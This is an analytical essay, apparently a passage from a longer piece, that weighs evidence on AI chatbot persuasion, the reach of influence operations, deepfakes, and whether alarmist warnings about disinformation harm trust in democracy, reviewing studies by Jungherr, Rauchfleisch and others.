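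The other doubt is whether a chatbot does anything that a skilled human can't. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had picked the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash bonuses. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

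The AI's advantage probably came from how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about cheap human substitutes therefore applies to a fake photograph, which costs a few hundred dollars, but not to conversation, because no campaign could hire enough world-class debaters to talk with a hundred thousand voters.

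Lin's team found that its chatbots were much more persuasive than advertisements usually are in other studies. But Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the two directly by randomly assigning people to watch a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds or talk to a chatbot about the same policy. Across three issues, they found no consistent evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and later ones may do better. Still, their result is a reason to be cautious about laboratory findings, because advertisements also change minds when researchers pay people to watch them, yet field experiments on real campaigns find average effects close to zero.

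### Getting voters into the conversation

Participants in these experiments had agreed to be studied, and those in Lin's knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In the *Science* experiments, they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. People who have started such a conversation therefore seem willing to continue it, but these experiments don't show whether they would start one with a political campaign.

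In the invented country described earlier, a fake video reached 500,000 of 10 million voters and changed 1,000 votes. Suppose instead that a campaign gets 1% of voters, or 100,000 people, to talk with its chatbot. If the conversations change four votes in every hundred, a generous reading of a four-point shift, and a third of those changes last until election day, about 1,300 votes stay changed, from a fifth of the video's audience. If only 0.1% of voters talk with the chatbot, the total is about 130. A rival party's chatbot would cancel out some of these changes.

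Jungherr's argument has therefore lost much of its support on persuasion but kept most of it on reach. Chen and colleagues concluded that traditional campaign methods were much easier to scale up than chatbots because of the cost of getting people to engage. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine being contacted by a human campaigner or a chatbot, and found that they reacted less favorably to AI and to attempts at persuasion. But campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and some now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, according to the June 2026 study. None of the experiments above measured the effect of such conversations in a real election.

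Voters may also turn to chatbots on their own initiative. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. That is roughly 20 million people. Most political queries in the data Bode and Groome describe were factual, such as when the election was, and far fewer asked for advice on whom to vote for. These people were using ordinary chatbots that nobody had told to campaign. Simon and Altay note that no AI company has said it will let parties deliver targeted messages through its systems, though they can't rule out that a company might slant its own chatbot for political reasons.

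Elizabeth Seger's 2023 forecast of mass persuasion by AI agents and personalised targeting looks more accurate than most made that year. Persuasive agents arrived within about two years, but personalisation has mattered less than she expected, and the agents have not yet reached a mass audience.

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, first released in 2025, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned that coordinated AI personas could infiltrate online communities and create the appearance of a consensus that doesn't exist. A small version of this has already happened. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to run seven imaginary journalists, as Ahmed recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026). The operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories, and legitimate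 news outlets published some of them. Placing stories this way gets around the problem of reach because the outlets already have readers, but these outlets were small and medium-sized, so their audiences presumably were too.

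## Whether warnings about disinformation do harm of their own

The Iranian operatives needed news outlets to publish their stories. Jungherr thinks foreign propagandists often reach a much larger audience without getting anything published, because journalists and politicians warn the public about them. He argues that these warnings can damage trust in democracy even when the propaganda persuades hardly anyone.

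### The moral panic argument

In 2021, Jungherr and Ralph Schroeder called the fear of disinformation a moral panic and offered an explanation for it. Until recently, news organisations and political parties had a near monopoly on deciding which people and opinions got public attention, but digital media ended it. Anyone can now publish, and people whose views had no place in the established parties can find one another and organise. Jungherr and Schroeder count Black Lives Matter and Fridays for Future among the results, along with xenophobic and anti-democratic parties. In their view, many people sense that public life has changed but struggle to say how, so they blame its most visible oddities, such as bots and fake news.

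They also think the panic is convenient for platforms, news organisations and parties, which can avoid discussing how their own practices shape what the public sees while everyone argues about the latest fake. In *Foundational questions for the regulation of digital disinformation* (2024), Jungherr argued that regulators who struggle to control American and Chinese platforms can also use the supposed danger to justify stronger intervention. He repeated some people's charge that researchers in his own field win attention and funding by inflating the threat.

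The evidence on reach supports the claim that fear of disinformation is out of proportion, at least for websites. The explanation for the fear is harder to test. Jungherr and Schroeder present unease about changes in the media as the most plausible source, but they have no data showing that the people who feel this unease are the ones who fear disinformation. A simpler explanation for some of the fear may be that prominent politicians have told large and consequential lies in public. Jungherr would reply that this is a reason to worry about politicians, not digital media. Motives are also weak evidence against a warning, since a regulator may want more power and still be right about the danger.

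### The 50,000 accounts

At Science Media Center Germany's June 2024 briefing, Jungherr gave journalists an example from their own work. Investigators had identified 50,000 pro-Russian accounts. The press reported the number of accounts, how much they had posted and how cleverly the investigators had tracked them down. As far as he knew, no reporter had tried to find out how many people the accounts reached, who shared their posts, or whether they had influenced what other people or the media discussed.

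He said that coverage of the accounts by *Tagesschau*, Germany's best-known television news programme, had incomparably more reach and effect than the accounts themselves. He thought Russia and China invest in such operations because they count on Western media and regulators to amplify them and so undermine trust in Western institutions.

Jungherr is probably right about reach. OpenAI had just reported that five covert campaigns using its models had found only tiny audiences, and Philipp Müller told the same briefing that he found this plausible, although the company has its own interests. But reach differs from effect, as Jungherr often points out, and he gave no figures for either the programme or the accounts. His complaint that nobody had measured the accounts' influence also applies to his own comparison. His account of Russian motives is also a guess. If Russia mainly wants to wear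 down trust through years of repetition, as Müller believes, the accounts could be worth paying for even if no journalist noticed them.

Müller nevertheless shares some of the concern. At Science Media Center Germany's January 2025 briefing, he said that heavily dramatised coverage of social media may harm democracy more than the discussions on social media do. He drew partly on Jungherr's research, so his agreement isn't independent evidence.

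### An experiment with two articles

The main evidence is a preregistered experiment by Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch of National Taiwan University. They reasoned that people who think the other side's voters have fallen for lies have little reason to listen to those voters or accept losing to them. Alarmist warnings might therefore weaken support for democracy by encouraging this belief.

On 9 May 2022, they surveyed 1,790 Americans from an online panel, randomly divided into three groups of about 600. The first group read a short alarmist article, written to look like journalism, about studies that people often cite to show the dangers of disinformation and about how governments had reacted. The second read a balanced article that described the same studies in almost the same words and added others on the limited reach and effects of false content. Neither article contained anything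 untrue. The control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

The table shows how far each group's average differed from the control group's, in points on those scales. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Outcome | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat of disinformation | +0.17* | −0.81* |
| Satisfaction with how US democracy works | −0.19* | 0.00 |
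| Support for restricting speech online | +0.19* | +0.02 |
| Accepting election results | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Support for open debate | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Exempting politicians and news media from fact-checks and takedowns | −0.16 | −0.05 |

The alarmist article's effects were small. A change of 0.19 is equivalent to about one reader in five moving by a single point. The effect on satisfaction with democracy had a p-value of .041, which means that if the article did nothing, chance would still produce a difference this large about four times in a hundred. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that this only just meets the usual cut-off of five in a hundred, and they ask other researchers to check the result. They also tested seven outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely. Under the strictest common correction for seven tests, none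 of the alarmist article's effects would be significant. All three effects are more credible because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch publicly predicted them before collecting the data. But they also predicted that the article would make people less willing to accept election results and open debate, and it had no significant effect on either.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch offer a reasonable explanation for the small effects. The control group already rated the threat of disinformation at 5.6 out of 7, which left little room for another warning to raise it. They suspect that years of such warnings had already produced most of their effect.

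The balanced article is a bigger problem for their theory. It reduced the perceived threat by almost five times as much as the alarmist article increased it, yet satisfaction with democracy and support for restrictions barely moved. If fear of disinformation makes people less satisfied with democracy, reducing that fear so much should have made them more satisfied. In the control group, people who saw a greater threat were less satisfied with democracy, but that correlation doesn't show which caused which, or whether something else caused both. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may respond more strongly to alarm than to reassurance, which could be true, but they didn't test it.

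Readers also probably did not see the balanced article as balanced. In a pilot with 150 people, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked how big a problem each article portrayed disinformation to be, from 1 (no problem at all) to 7 (an extremely big problem). Readers rated the alarmist article 6.72 and the balanced one 2.19. Many seem to have taken the balanced article to mean that there was little to worry about.

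Whether more support for restricting speech is a harm depends partly on one's politics. One question was whether the government should restrict false information online "even if it limits people from freely publishing or accessing information". Jungherr and Rauchfleisch find agreement troubling, but someone who believes that false information is dangerous could accept that trade-off without being less committed to democracy.

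### What he tells journalists

Jungherr describes this experiment in stronger terms than its results support. He told the June 2024 briefing that alarmist warnings have the damaging effect on democracy "that we attribute to disinformation itself" (translated). But no group in the experiment read any disinformation, so the experiment can't show whether warnings or disinformation do more damage. The alarmist article made people slightly less satisfied with how American democracy was working, but it did not significantly weaken their support for democracy as a system.

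He made a similar claim in May 2025 at re:publica, a large digital conference in Berlin, where he, Josephine Schmitt and Miriam Milzner presented "warning against disinformation does no harm" as a myth. According to bidt, he said that people who receive alarmist warnings "also become more sceptical about democracy and the public". Schmitt and Milzner later argued more cautiously that premature alarmism can do more harm than good, according to *Real Danger or Moral Panic?* (2025) from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Bochum, where Schmitt works. Jungherr was also more cautious in his April 2023 slides, which listed both disinformation and warnings about it as possible causes of declining trust.

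Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects of warnings to accumulate because people see so many of them. This is quite plausible, but the effects of repeated lies could accumulate too. Müller makes that argument about disinformation, and Jungherr gives it much less weight there. He also says that the effects of a single message usually fade as people forget it. The participants answered questions immediately after reading, so nobody knows whether the drop in satisfaction lasted until the next day.

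A newer experiment casts more doubt on the effect on satisfaction with democracy. In *Too Much Alarmism?*, a paper for the European Consortium for Political Research, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues tested alarmist, balanced and reassuring messages on about 2,300 people each in Austria and the Czech Republic. None of the messages significantly changed satisfaction with democracy. The alarmist ones did increase polarisation compared with the other two. This is a different harm from the one Jungherr describes, but it is still a reason to avoid alarmist messages.

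These findings are preliminary, and the two experiments used different balanced messages. The European one acknowledged the threat and stressed what individuals could do about it, while Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's gave evidence that the threat was limited. Still, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected stronger effects in countries where people hear fewer alarmist warnings than Americans do. If Austria and the Czech Republic are such countries, the European result was the opposite. For now, it is reasonable to believe that alarmist warnings make people more worried, but the evidence that they make people less satisfied with democracy is weak.

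### Reading about AI in campaigns

Neither article in the 2022 experiment was about AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) is closer to the subject. It reports three preregistered studies of more than 7,600 Americans, conducted between April and June 2024.

In the first study, 1,199 people judged different ways in which campaigns use AI. They evidently distinguished deception from routine campaign work, although many worried about both. Of these people, 76% worried about fake grassroots campaigns on social media and 72% about deepfakes attacking an opponent, but only 50% worried about campaigns using AI to allocate their resources.

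The second study randomly assigned 1,985 people to read about the use of AI for deception, for contacting voters or for running a campaign, or to read nothing. Of those who read about deception, 38% agreed that the development and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately "for the time being", compared with 29% of those who read nothing. Those who read about deception also felt less in control of their own lives, but the reading had no significant effect on how fair they thought elections were.

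In the third study, the researchers told Democrats, Republicans and independents that candidates from one of the two main parties had used AI to deceive. Democrats and Republicans saw their own party's alleged conduct as a breach of norms, but they didn't rate the party any lower than people in the control group did. Independents didn't rate the accused party any lower either.

Jungherr and colleagues worry that deception by campaigns could lead to sweeping restrictions on AI. A halt to powerful AI would be a blunt response to deepfakes in political ads, since it would also stop research and medical uses unrelated to elections. But the rise in support for a halt from 29% to 38% is weak evidence of a panic. The participants had read about deceptive uses of AI, and the possibility that politicians will misuse a technology is a sensible reason to want more caution. Jungherr and colleagues call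 the preference for safety "rational in light of perceived threats". The participants also became more supportive of stricter oversight of AI in elections, so some may have endorsed a halt mainly to show that they wanted action of some kind.

The result on fairness is at least as important for Jungherr's wider argument. He has warned since 2023 that fear of manipulation gives losers an excuse to reject an election. His 2022 experiment found that alarmist warnings had no significant effect on acceptance of election results, and this one found that reading about AI deception had no significant effect on perceived fairness. His most serious concern about warnings therefore has little experimental support so far, although both experiments used short texts, and a defeated candidate who spends weeks blaming deepfakes might have far more influence.

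The third study also gives a reason to regulate deception even if it persuades very few voters. A party that deceives people with AI appears to lose no goodwill, so it has little reason to stop. Meanwhile, the public becomes more hostile to the technology, which also hurts those who use it honestly. AI advertising grew in 2026 and a shrinking proportion of the ads disclosed their use of AI, as one would expect under those incentives. A real scandal might hurt a party more than a paragraph in a survey did, because journalists and opponents would keep talking about it. Jungherr and colleagues accept that their short texts may understate such effects.

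### Real evidence that people call fake

Elizabeth Seger's worry that people will dismiss real evidence as fake is harder to answer with studies of reach or persuasion, because this can happen without anyone making a deepfake or getting voters to watch one. A politician caught on camera can now say the recording is fake, and supporters who want to believe this have a plausible reason to do so.

Henshall gives two examples from 2019, years before ChatGPT. In Gabon, plotters used an allegation that a video of President Ali Bongo was fake to justify an attempted coup. In Malaysia, a video seemed to show a cabinet minister having sex with a political aide, and claims that somebody had altered it with AI reduced its impact. Neither case shows how often such claims work or whether they change votes. But most studies of the 2024 elections counted deepfakes, and that method would miss such claims.

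Seger's point weakens Jungherr's case that AI changes little, because it describes a harm that can occur even if nobody sees false content. But it also strengthens his case against alarmism, because the excuse that a recording is fake works best when the public thinks convincing fakes are everywhere. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite two experiments by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow, who found that warnings about political deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve videos but no better at telling which were real. Such warnings could therefore help a politician discredit a real video. By contrast, voters who know that fact-checkers found few deepfakes in 2024 have a reason to be suspicious when someone dismisses an embarrassing recording as AI.

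Playing down the threat also carries a risk, since elections may stay calm partly because people prepared for trouble. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that included work on marking AI-made images and audio, and Meta and Google announced rules for political ads. Henshall reports that technology companies were wary of the kind of reputational damage Meta had suffered over the 2020 election, so public alarm was part of the reason they acted. Nobody has shown that these measures prevented much, and Jungherr doubts that they could, but a quiet election doesn't prove they were unnecessary.

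Jungherr accepts part of this. He wrote in 2024 that underplaying the risks helps nobody, especially as geopolitical conflicts grow and states coordinate influence operations. His unqualified forecast about that year's European election came close to doing so. Eberl and colleagues found that balanced messages made people more willing to speak up against false claims but reported no such gain from reassuring ones, so reassurance may make the public less anxious without preparing it better.

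### His advice to journalists and regulators

Jungherr wants journalists to keep covering disinformation, but when they report a campaign, he wants them to say who is behind it, if they know, and give the evidence on how many people it reached and whether it had any effect. For the 50,000 accounts, this would have meant reporting more than their number. At the same briefing, Müller distinguished general alarm from the correction of particular falsehoods. He said that researchers no longer think corrections usually backfire. Corrections rarely win over committed believers, but they reassure the majority who already doubted the claim. Journalists can therefore debunk a popular fake without much fear of making things worse.

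Jungherr argues that those who want new rules should have to show that the danger outweighs the harm to free speech, since a government or company that decides what is false can also silence its critics. He points out that truth is often unclear during a crisis, and that people tend to see the label "disinformation" as a political weapon. He would rather have regulators focus on who is trying to manipulate the public than on whether each statement is true, because a hostile state can also divide a country with true statements.

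These are good reasons to be wary of broad laws against falsehood. But his standard of proof is hard to meet while the platforms hold the data, so in practice it favours doing nothing. He also applies it unevenly, calling the harms of inflated fears "considerable" although his own experiment found only small effects.

His later work with Rauchfleisch and Wuttke suggests a more practical approach. They oppose a blanket ban on AI in campaigns and want rules that separate deception from useful work such as translating leaflets or answering voters' questions. A ban on campaigns publishing realistic fake footage of an opponent without labelling it as fake would fit this approach well. To enforce it, a court would need to establish who published the video and whether the opponent really said those words, but not whether a political argument was true.

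Such a rule would work best against parties and candidates, who can be identified and have money to lose, but it would do little about anonymous or foreign accounts. Jungherr noted in 2023 that watermarks have the same weakness, because forgers can avoid them. Sacha Altay similarly told Henshall that the worst offenders are the least likely to label their political ads. Cameras and news organisations could instead attach a verifiable record of origin to genuine footage. That wouldn't depend on the honesty of forgers, and it would make real recordings harder to dismiss.
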